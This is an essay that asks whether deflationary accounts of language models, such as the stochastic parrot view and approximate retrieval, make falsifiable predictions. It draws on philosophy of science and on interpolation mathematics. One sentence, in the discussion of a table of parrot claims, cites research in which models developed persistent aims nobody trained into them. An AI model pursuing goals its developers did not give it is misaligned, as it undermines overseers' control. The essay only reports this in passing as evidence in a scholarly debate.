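# Do deflationary accounts of language models make falsifiable predictions?

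## What deflationary accounts claim and what makes a claim falsifiable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce more text. The leading models now match or beat people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree sharply about why. Some credit the models with a form of reasoning or understanding. Others give deflationary accounts, which explain the successes by retrieval, recombination or shallow pattern matching alone. Millière and Buckner use the term in roughly this sense in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the related word "deflationism" to doubts about whether language models have minds, which is a wider question.

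Critics of deflationary accounts complain that no result could count against these accounts, because someone can always explain a model's behavior afterwards as pattern matching. The complaint concerns the form of the accounts more than their truth, because a claim that fits every possible result gives no reason to expect one result over another.

### How a language model is built

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called weights) that together turn an input into an output. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of them. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the software for OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while GPT-3's treats "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". The splitting of numbers explains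 much of why models can get long sums wrong, which might otherwise be mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A trained model will probably rank "be" highest after "To be or not to". Training runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model writes by adding a probable next token to the sequence and repeating the process with the longer sequence. Language models are usually transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to process each token based on the tokens around it. For example, attention can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

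This stage, called pretraining, uses trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then train the base model further, first on curated pairs of prompts and responses and then on people's rankings of its answers. To make a reasoning model, they also train it to write out long intermediate steps before it answers.

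Facts about training may limit what a model can learn, but they seldom settle what a particular model has learned. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that language models cannot reason because they are trained to predict the next token and therefore do nothing else. The argument ignores later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped brains for reproduction, for example, but brains can also do algebra. To establish what a model has learned, a deflationary account has to make some claim about the trained model, which observation can then test.

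### Retrieval and recombination

Deflationary accounts rely mainly on two slogans. The first, "retrieval of patterns", is the claim that a model answers by finding stored training text, or something close to it. The second, "stochastic recombination", is the claim that a model produces new text by joining pieces or patterns from its training, chosen partly by chance.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known statement of the recombination view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and not by meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot.

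Bender and colleagues gave two grounds for denying that BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and related models, all older than ChatGPT, understand language. They argued from experiments that carefully changing test questions to remove accidental cues to the right answer exposes the models' lack of understanding. They also argued from theory that the models could not have learned meaning, because training text contains only the form of language and nobody ever shared thoughts with them as a speaker does with a listener. A newer model that kept its score on the altered questions would undermine the experimental argument but not the theoretical one, which doesn't depend on test scores.

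Other deflationary phrases include "just pattern matching", "rephrasing the web" and "a massive look-up table". *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects them and concedes that they are not entirely wrong, because a model very likely contains many components that detect patterns. The question for falsifiability is whether calling a performance "pattern matching" rules anything out.

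The look-up table has a long history in philosophy. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long typed conversation with a human judge. A large and clever team writes down every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour ends. Its replies would be sensible whatever the judge typed, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies is the programmers'.

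No real model is such a table. On a rough estimate that Block discusses, an hour-long test takes about 100 sentences, and there are some 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument required only that the machine be logically possible. Real models have a limited capacity to memorize, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière and Buckner report.

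Block meant the thought experiment to show that whether a system is intelligent depends on its internal processing as well as its behavior. "Retrieval" is also a claim about internal processing, and it predicts nothing about behavior until someone specifies how much the store holds and how the search works. With those details, the claim is easy to refute. A table of known, limited size cannot reply sensibly, except by luck, to a remark its makers did not foresee. Literal look-up is therefore a clear hypothesis, but it is false of language models. Block also mentioned a simpler machine, with a small table and a bag of tricks, that might do as well as most people in such a test. Present-day deflationary accounts are closer to that hybrid, but nobody has specified what the tricks are.

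Memorization is still a real effect. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned the labels of millions of items even though the labels were random and there was no rule to learn. A high test score may therefore come from contamination, which means that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student finding the answer key online. They propose treating the look-up machine as a null hypothesis, to be accepted unless evidence overturns it, much as researchers on animal behavior first ask whether a reflex or simple conditioning could explain a clever act. They think the evidence does overturn it, because models can flexibly blend patterns from their training data into new outputs.

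That last phrase is strikingly close to "stochastic recombination". The two philosophers offer it as a reason to think that models are more than look-up tables, and they add that a tradition in philosophy grounds intelligence and even creativity in the flexible copying of abstract patterns. A deflationist could use nearly the same words to dismiss the models. More careful skeptics say that models succeed by interpolation, so they do well on inputs sufficiently like their training examples and fail on inputs further away. That sounds more definite, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently like".

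### What makes a claim falsifiable

Suppose someone says that a friend cannot really cook and only reproduces recipes from the one cookbook in her kitchen. This claim is falsifiable because it rules out something a dinner guest could observe, namely a good dish that is not in the book.

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traced the idea back to Vienna in 1919, where he worked for a time with the psychologist Alfred Adler. He once described a case to Adler that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained it using the theory, although he had never seen the child, and appealed to his "thousandfold experience". Popper began to suspect that the theory could explain any behavior. It could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a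 man who gives his life trying to save the child both feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced. If the eclipse observations of 1919 had shown no displacement, that would have counted against the theory. Popper held that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that the more it forbids, the better it is.

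Popper thought an irrefutable theory could still be true. He granted that Freud and Adler had probably seen important things. Likewise, a deflationary account that is compatible with any observation might be right about language models, but its supporters could not cite the models' behavior as evidence for it.

Suppose the friend serves an excellent fish stew that is not in the book. The claim could still be true, because it ruled out the stew only with the help of auxiliary assumptions: that she owns a single cookbook, that no relative taught her the dish, and that the guest read the index properly. Any of these could be false instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that when a prediction fails, we know that something in the whole group of premises is wrong, but not what. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about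 physics, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. Quine thought that people could keep any belief if they changed enough of their other beliefs, even if they had to decide that they were hallucinating.

Good scientists blame auxiliary assumptions too. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers similarly proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Both defenses of Newton's theory had the same logical form, and it took further observation to show which was correct.

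The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this into a way of judging attempts to rescue a theory from failed predictions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he assessed a whole series of theories together. The theories share a hard core that their supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The series is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor the rivals did, and if some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Newton's theory was progressive, and let Halley predict when and where a comet would return some seventy-two years ahead. Lakatos's example of a degenerating series was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prophecy with something "cooked up after the event".

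In the cook example, "there must be a second cookbook in the drawer" is a respectable reply because the guest can test it by looking in the drawer for a book that contains the stew. "She has blended patterns from recipes she has read" also explains the stew, but it would have explained a curry or a cake just as well. It is an ad hoc revision, meaning that it saves the claim from a failed prediction without making a new one.

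Popper would have agreed with much of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he let scientists change an auxiliary assumption as long as the change aimed at new, falsifiable predictions. Lakatos was more patient with theories. Copernicus's astronomy implied that the nearer stars should shift a little against the more distant ones as the earth moves, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries later. Astronomers were right to keep the theory in the meantime. It would be just as hasty to reject a deflationary account over one awkward result or one patch, but a series of patches that never predict anything does count against it.

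### The charge against deflationary accounts

A deflationary account also needs auxiliary assumptions before it can predict a test result, such as what the training data contained and how close a stored example must be to count as the source of an answer. Developers often keep the data secret, so the reply that "something similar must have been in there" can be impossible to check. A determined admirer of the models could likewise explain away every failure, since, as Millière and Buckner point out, a failure may come from some obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

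At least one version of the parrot view has been specific enough to test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a preprint with initial results, used tasks resembling small invented languages, in which the meaning of an instruction favored one response and familiar wording favored another. Across three independent families of rules, models shifted in the direction predicted from the meaning, and for every rule at least one model clearly followed it. The preprint concludes that the strong parrot hypothesis fails even for base models, but that surface patterns still strongly constrain them. The results cover only part of a larger set of rules, and even if they hold up, a defender of the parrot view can reply that following an invented rule is just another pattern.

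Critics object to this kind of reply. *What does it mean that AI is "remixing existing work"?* (2025), a blog post, calls the remixing claim unverifiable because the answer depends on "how finely we chop the pieces". If the pieces can be single letters, every English novel is a remix. Its author asked ChatGPT to merge the names of imaginary couples, and from Ricky Alyson and Rowland Zeb it produced "Rilyand" and "Zeblyson". These may well be new words, but they are made of old fragments.

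*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) defends a deflationary view and considers the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tasks. It replies that a model resembles a student who has seen many worked solutions and can match a new problem "in the same format". This could be a falsifiable prediction that models will fail when the format changes, but only if someone specifies in advance which problems share a format. The paper also cites tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt asked for criticism, but those models are now several generations old.

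*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that people who rely on the parrot metaphor may underestimate the models and so become more vulnerable to the risks of using them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds that the label "stochastic parrot" covers several distinct claims, some already refuted, some still open and some unfalsifiable.

Critics charge that defenders of deflationary accounts keep broadening their terms to fit what models can do. At first, "pattern" means a stored passage. When a model writes a sentence that no one has written before, defenders expand "pattern" to include joining phrases. When a model solves a problem with new numbers, they call the problem "similar" to old ones because the format is the same, and when the format changes too, they say the similarity lies in some more abstract structure. They adjust the terms after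 each success, but never say what the next model will be unable to do. This accusation is about how people have argued, and it may be true of some deflationary accounts and false of others.

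## Working out which claim is being made

Someone who calls a language model a stochastic parrot may mean that it copies word frequencies, that it has no goals of its own, or that it lacks a soul. A test result could count against the claim about word frequencies but not the claim about souls. Judging whether a critic has stretched a claim to fit new results therefore requires knowing the original claim and which results it rules out.

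### Seven versions of the parrot claim

The LessWrong essay mentioned earlier separates seven claims that people make when they call language models parrots. The table lists each claim with an observation that would refute it and the essay's verdict on it.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | A model only reproduces how often tokens follow one another in its training text | Internal states that track what the text is about and affect the answer | False of transformers |
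| No reasoning process | A model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning, even when its answers are right | Finding those operations in a model, if someone has said what they are | Increasingly hard to defend as a general claim |
| By-product of optimization | Apparent reasoning is a surface pattern left by training, and it will collapse on unfamiliar tasks | Steady accuracy on tasks unlike the training examples | "very ill, or dying" |
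| Frozen knowledge | A model cannot revise its beliefs, because its weights stay fixed after training | A model that revises its beliefs when it meets new evidence | Fails, at least now |
| No social standing | Reasoning requires answering to other people for one's claims, which a model cannot do | No test of ability, only a change in whether people can hold models to account | "caged, rather than killed" |
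| No goals | Reasoning serves ends, and a model has none of its own | A model that keeps pursuing an end nobody gave it | Dead, if it is an empirical claim |
| No soul or consciousness | Reasoning needs an ingredient that no computation supplies | Nothing a model could do | Immune to any show of ability |

Whether the Markov chain version is correct depends on what the term means. In a Markov chain, each step depends only on the current state. The n-gram models that came before neural networks worked this way. They counted how often each word followed the few words before it, and chose the next word from those counts. A transformer that reads a fixed number of tokens is also formally a Markov chain if its "state" is all the text it can currently read, but that description rules out almost nothing. The claim that the model works from a table of counts fails, because a passage of several thousand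 tokens has almost certainly never occurred before and the table would have no entry for it. A commenter on the essay also doubted that the stochastic parrots paper made the Markov claim, since it describes "big steps" between n-gram models and transformers. The commenter took the paper to mean only that a pretrained model predicts likely tokens from the preceding text, which is true of base models.

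The claim that models lack a reasoning process is testable only if its supporter specifies the process. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does this by holding that reasoning requires explicit symbols, with variables and rules for combining them. A network that reasoned reliably without these would prove him wrong. A critic who insists only that a model's reasoning is not "true" reasoning hasn't said what to look for, and the essay treats that position as a rewording of the soul version.

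The essay calls the by-product claim the most clearly falsifiable of the seven because it predicts that models will fail on unfamiliar tasks. According to the essay, the evidence is going against the claim. It cites expert-level results in mathematics and research that found partly coherent models of the world inside some language models. The claim's testable content is its prediction of failure, which remains vague until someone specifies how unfamiliar a task has to be.

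Some critics revised the frozen-knowledge claim when it was challenged. Before the stochastic parrots paper appeared, GPT-3 could already learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The critics replied that this was not real updating, because the weights had not changed. The revised claim is still falsifiable, since a system could change its weights as it learns. The essay's author believes that newer systems do, and a commenter who doubted the essay's example suggested others that fit better. If a critic then said that changing the weights isn't real updating either, few possible observations could still count against the claim. The claim about goals can become hard to falsify in the same way. The essay cites research in which models developed persistent aims that nobody had trained into them, and a critic can always answer that such aims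 do not count.

The claim about social standing doesn't predict what models can do. If reasoning means giving reasons to others and being accountable for them, a model could meet every other standard for reasoning flawlessly and still not count as reasoning. The claim may matter a great deal in deciding who is responsible for a model's bad advice, but it gives no reason to expect the advice to be bad.

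People can agree that language models are stochastic parrots while holding quite different versions of the claim, and a critic whose version fails can switch to another without saying so. A distinction from the essay's comments helps readers notice such a switch. The claim that understanding a language requires a shared social life may be a descriptive theory of how understanding comes about, in which case a machine that used language well without a shared social life would be evidence against it. It may instead be a prescriptive rule that nothing without a social life counts as understanding, whatever it does. The commenter thinks that skeptics have moved toward the prescriptive version as models have improved.

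### Explanations from a model's origin

The table omits perhaps the most common deflationary remark, that a language model only predicts the next token. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) distinguishes this from the parrot claim, which is about meaning. A parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything, while a system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to what they mean. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who accepts as "an engineering fact" that models predict tokens, and adds that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the models have not seen before. So the remark is deflationary only with the further claim that predicting tokens excludes reasoning.

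Adding this without further argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the mistake with household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started to play with it and the manufacturer added colors and molds. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water and seem to have left the formula much the same, so on this view it is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant. Language models are more like Play-Doh because developers then train them to answer questions and give advice, though whether this later training taught them to reason is a separate question.

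*Deflating Deflationism* makes the more damaging charge that explanations of this kind predict nothing. It calls them etiological, meaning that they appeal to how a model came about or how it produces its output. Some are meant to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary. For example, if the training text was full of people describing their experiences, a model can describe experiences without having any. Others are meant to show that a model's history rules out an ability. The stochastic parrots paper, for instance, says that training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

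An argument that reasoning is superfluous works only if the explanation from origins is a rival to the explanation from reasoning, and a better one. Often both explanations can be true. A model that learns to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has learned to predict a token, and it may also have learned some logic. The deflationist has a stronger case with reports of conscious experience, as the paper grants, because the training text plausibly explains them completely.

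Where the explanations do compete, the one based on the model's origins is simpler, but simplicity is decisive only if the two are otherwise equally good. Suppose a model passes the Sally-Anne test, a standard test of whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look. A model with a general grasp of what people believe should also pass when the characters, objects and setting change, while one that superficially matched the story to similar ones in its training text should start to fail. The explanation that developers trained the model to predict tokens is compatible with both outcomes, because such training could have produced either kind of model. *Deflating Deflationism* compares this to explaining human behavior as matter in motion, which applies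 to everything people do but doesn't predict what they will do.

Deflationists often predict fragility. The paper answers that this prediction comes from the hypothesis of superficial matching, not from facts about training. That is true of the bare claim that models predict tokens, but not of every fact about a model's origin. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. They point out that token prediction alone cannot explain why the baseball model knows about pitchers of the 1970s but not about whisking an egg. The training text, which is part of the model's origin, does explain this, and anyone who had read it could have predicted the difference.

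*Deflating Deflationism* itself gives another example, tracing the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry" to the way the word is split into tokens. Someone who knew about the tokens could have predicted trouble with other words too. Millière and Buckner go further, mentioning mathematical proofs that transformers cannot solve certain computational problems unless developers modify their design or the way they produce answers. These proofs concern untrained models and rule out quite a lot of possible behavior.

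A deflationist's best reply is therefore to say more about the origin. Training rewards whatever lowers the prediction error. Shallow cues are often easier to learn than general rules, so one could argue that a model will rely on them wherever the training text supplies them. This predicts fragility, specifically on questions where the usual cues point to the wrong answer. Opponents can object that, with enough varied text, a single rule for addition may be easier to learn than millions of separate sums. Which is easier for a given model has to be tested, because it doesn't follow from the objective of predicting tokens.

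Explanations that appeal to the training data can also come only in hindsight. Millière and Buckner observe that it is not very mysterious for a model to produce plausible chess moves if it has read thousands of chess games, but that nobody can reliably foresee all of a model's abilities before training it. A deflationist would be making a prediction if they counted the games and said how well the model would play before it played, rather than looking for the games to explain why it had played well.

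An argument that a model can't have an ability because of its history has to show that the ability requires a certain kind of history and that models lack that history. *Deflating Deflationism* doubts that anyone has shown either. Training on people's rankings of answers may well teach a model something about what its readers want. Cognitive scientists also disagree about what most mental abilities require, including whether a being needs a body to feel pain.

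### The predictions of Bender and Koller

Another complaint in the comments on the LessWrong essay is that its list leaves out grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. Bender and Koller (2020) based an argument on grounding in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a year before the stochastic parrots paper. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contains expressions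 but not intents, so they conclude that it has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and write to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what this means, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

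Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2 and printed the first five answers. One was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another was to place the sticks over one's head. They also prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model).

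GPT-3, which came out the same year, counts against this last remark. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition, and it could do simple sums. Bender and Koller introduced the sum as an example of a task that requires connecting language to an external world, in this case the world of arithmetic. If a pure language model gets sums right, then either it can make that connection or sums don't require it. This is a problem for their argument even if, as a defender may say, they cannot have meant the remark literally because any model could memorize one sentence about three and five.

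The bear prediction is harder to score. One critic claimed that language models could handle the original prompts before the end of 2020. Others reply that nobody has tested a system like the octopus, which had only two islanders' messages to learn from, while real models are trained on text about bears, sticks and catapults. Bender and Koller partly ruled out this reply themselves by writing that the amount of text is irrelevant to their point. They reasoned that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This treats the octopus as something like Block's look-up machine and leaves out systems that learn general patterns and apply them to new messages. The prompt also lacks an agreed right answer, since the standard advice is to fight back against a black bear but usually to play dead when a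 grizzly attacks.

Bender and Koller describe two other experiments more precisely. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without seeing what the programs do, and must then give the output of a program. In the other, it trains on English text and on photographs, with no link between the two, and must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call these tests "ridiculous" because the training leaves out what the tests require. These are still the clearest predictions in the paper, since they specify both the training data and the test.

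Chatbots that answer questions about photographs do not refute the prediction about dogs, because their training pairs pictures with text. Some critics point to systems that connect an image network to a text-trained model without changing the text model's weights, and take these as a sign that text alone had taught the model something about visible things. A defender can answer that the connecting parts learned from pictures paired with text. The Java prediction has a different weakness. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that code on GitHub includes tests that list inputs with their correct outputs. The two agreed that a system could learn from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. It is unclear why a model could not learn to recognize them from the surrounding code.

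### Whether the parrot phrase is a hypothesis

A wrong guess about sums may not affect the main argument. Bender and Koller call their conclusion a priori, meaning it rests on reasoning and needs no experiment. They borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a person who knows no Chinese could not learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. Asking which experiment would refute their conclusion is a little like asking which experiment would refute the claim that there is no largest prime number. Someone who disagrees should dispute the definitions or the steps of the argument.

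The parrot phrase can also be read as making no testable prediction. Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*, a published interview with Bender, discuss it as a metaphor that shapes how people talk about language models. Metaphors can enlighten or mislead, but they are not predictions about test scores. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treats the phrase as a "recharacterization" of OpenAI's chatbot that Sam Altman, the company's head, tried to defuse by tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot too. She describes chatbots as "only manipulating linguistic form", as the simple program ELIZA did in 1966 when it turned its users' statements into questions.

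If meaning is a link to things outside language, and a system has no such link, passing an exam does not create one. A high score therefore does not automatically refute this kind of argument. But nobody can use the argument to predict what a model will be unable to do.

Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and that the octopus's language would eventually diverge from that of a speaker who means something by it. These predictions follow from their definitions only with the extra premise that some tasks are impossible without meaning. The words "sufficiently sensitive" and "eventually" also make the predictions hard to refute, because a system that has passed every test so far might still fail a later one.

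Their discussion of translation shows how easily the extra premise can be given up. Some systems had learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without seeing any translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested concluding instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. This response is logically sound, and they deserve credit for stating it beforehand. But a defender could respond the same way about sums, the bear example or any other task, and after enough of these responses "understanding" would have no connection to anything a model does.

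The conceptual argument is open to dispute. The dictionary comparison shows that definitions alone do not tell a reader what words refer to, but it leaves open whether a vast body of text, written by people describing one shared world, contains enough information for a system to work out much about that world. Bender and Koller grant that models learn "some reflection of meaning", including which words are similar. Whether a good enough reflection would count as meaning depends on the definition of meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues expect much of the debate to depend on whether one accepts distributional semantics, which explains a word's meaning by the words it tends to occur with.

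In a footnote, Bender goes beyond metaphor and offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that models reason. She proposes that a model captures the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and that its testers mistake the result for reasoning. She adds that claims about a model's capabilities are unsupported without a theory of how the system, as built, answers correctly more often than chance. In the main text, she calls for severe testing of such systems before anyone uses them.

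The demand for a theory is reasonable, and researchers could in principle meet it by working out how a model reaches its answers. But Bender's hypothesis has the same weakness as explanations that appeal to origins. A system that captures the distribution of word forms might pass a severe test or fail it. Failure would be evidence against the claim that models reason, but it's hard to see which result would be evidence against Bender's hypothesis.

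### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, gives a deflationary account and a way to test it. He holds that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". Whereas a database returns a stored record exactly, a language model, in his view, pieces together a probable continuation of the prompt word by word, so it can produce text that looks original but cannot guarantee to reproduce a complete answer from memory. He calls such models "n-gram models on steroids" and describes GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3,001-gram model, because it predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones. Like the Markov label, this description is formally correct but doesn't specify how the model computes the next token from the previous 3,000.

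Kambhampati contrasts retrieval with principled reasoning, which can establish from first principles that an answer is right. A correct answer doesn't show which of the two produced it. His example is the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first time an interviewer asked it, the answer may have shown how the candidate thought. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied collections of interview questions, and a language model can study far more of these than any person.

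His solution is to replace the names of the objects and moves in a planning problem with unfamiliar ones. A typical problem asks for a series of moves that rearranges some stacks of blocks. Renaming keeps the problem's logical structure but makes it look much less like anything in the training text. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with the change. A system that plans should also cope, but a system that retrieves should do much worse. Kambhampati's group found that GPT-4 did much worse. The account also implies that a model should not reliably improve its plans by criticizing them, because its criticisms are retrieved guesses too.

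These predictions rule out specific results, but the account also leaves room to explain away counterevidence. Kambhampati sets no limit on how approximate the retrieval may be, so if a later model solved the renamed problems, a defender could say that it had retrieved the structure and ignored the names. He also says that if developers improved a model by training it further on planning problems, they would only have converted planning into retrieval. This may be partly right, since people also practice some procedures until they no longer have to think about them, but it means that no improvement from such training, however large, could count against him. Part of his case rests on the models' origins: he writes that nothing in how language models are trained or used suggests that they can reason in a principled way. The renaming test doesn't depend on that argument, and a model that did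 equally well under both sets of names would be a real problem for his account.

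## Whether interpolation can separate retrieval from generalization

Skeptics who say that models only interpolate seem to set the limit that Kambhampati's account lacks, because interpolation has a technical meaning. Estimating a child's height at seven from measurements at six and eight is interpolation. Using the same measurements to estimate the child's height at thirty is extrapolation, and the estimate would be far too high. If models only interpolate, they should do well between their training examples and badly beyond them, which sounds like a prediction that a test could refute.

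Whether a network is interpolating or extrapolating depends on how the inputs are represented. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an experiment in which Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network handled other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, which Marcus took to lie outside the training set. On the number line, though, odd numbers lie between even ones, as seven does between six and eight. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so a network trained only on even numbers never sees a 1 in the last place. The same failure therefore counts as failed interpolation on the number line and failed extrapolation in binary.

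### The convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use an exact definition. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolates when it lies outside. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. For two points it is the line between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. In general, x lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if

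x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N,

where no weight λᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1. (Researchers also say that a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data perfectly, which is a different idea.)

Each number that describes an input counts as one dimension, so a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction. If a dataset records only people's height and weight, a new person will usually fall inside the hull. With a hundred measurements, a new person is more likely to fall outside, because there are vastly more combinations of measurements in which they could be slightly more extreme than everyone in the data.

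Balestriero and colleagues support this with a theorem from 1988. It assumes that every point, including the new one, is drawn independently and uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, and it describes the limit as d grows. As they state it, the probability that the new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if the number of training points N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, the formula gives 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points. For d = 4,096, a common size for a language model's internal representation of a token, it gives 2²⁰⁴⁸/4,096, or about 10⁶¹³.

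Half of the theorem, as Balestriero and colleagues print it, is wrong. It implies that about 11 trillion points are enough for interpolation in 100 dimensions, which would be almost within reach because large language models train on trillions of tokens. But in d dimensions, 2^(d/2) is roughly the sample size at which a few of the points start to fall inside the hull of the others, and a typical new point still falls outside. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, calculated the share of the ball's volume that the hull fills, which is the chance that a new random point lands inside it. That share rises from almost none to almost all at about d^((d+1)/2) points. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) gives nearly the same figure, d^(d/2), and credits it to the mathematician Pivovarov. The correct threshold strengthens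 the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, because interpolation requires far more points than the printed theorem implies.

Real data do not fill a ball evenly, and their shape strongly affects how many training points are needed before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull. The table gives rough figures, because all the formulas describe limits for large d.

| Assumption about the points | Formula | d = 100 | d = 4,096 |
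|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball, as Balestriero and colleagues print it | 2^(d/2)/d | 10¹³ | 10⁶¹³ |
| Uniform in a ball, corrected | d^((d+1)/2) | 10¹⁰¹ | 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ |
| Bell curve in every direction | e^(d/2) | 5 × 10²¹ | 10⁸⁸⁹ |
| Training points at random corners of a cube, new point anywhere in the cube | (2/√e)^d | 2 × 10⁸ | 10³⁴⁴ |

In the last case, about 240 million training points would be enough in 100 dimensions, and researchers can collect that many. The claim that new points almost never fall inside the hull above 100 dimensions therefore depends on real data, not on the mathematics alone.

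Balestriero and colleagues studied handwritten digits, small color photographs and larger photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They cropped each image to a central patch or shrank it, then counted how many test images in each dataset lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixels, and was negligible long before they reached the full image. They then repeated the count with the internal features of an image network, since a defender could say that interpolation happens there and not among raw pixels. When they kept ten of the network's 512 features, 90% of the ImageNet test photographs lay inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with twenty features and 1% with thirty.

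Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, likewise reports that test images fall outside the hull in a network's 64-dimensional feature space. He also argues that a model with more parameters than it needs can take infinitely many forms that agree inside the hull and differ outside it. What the model does with a new image then depends on how developers train it as well as on the training examples.

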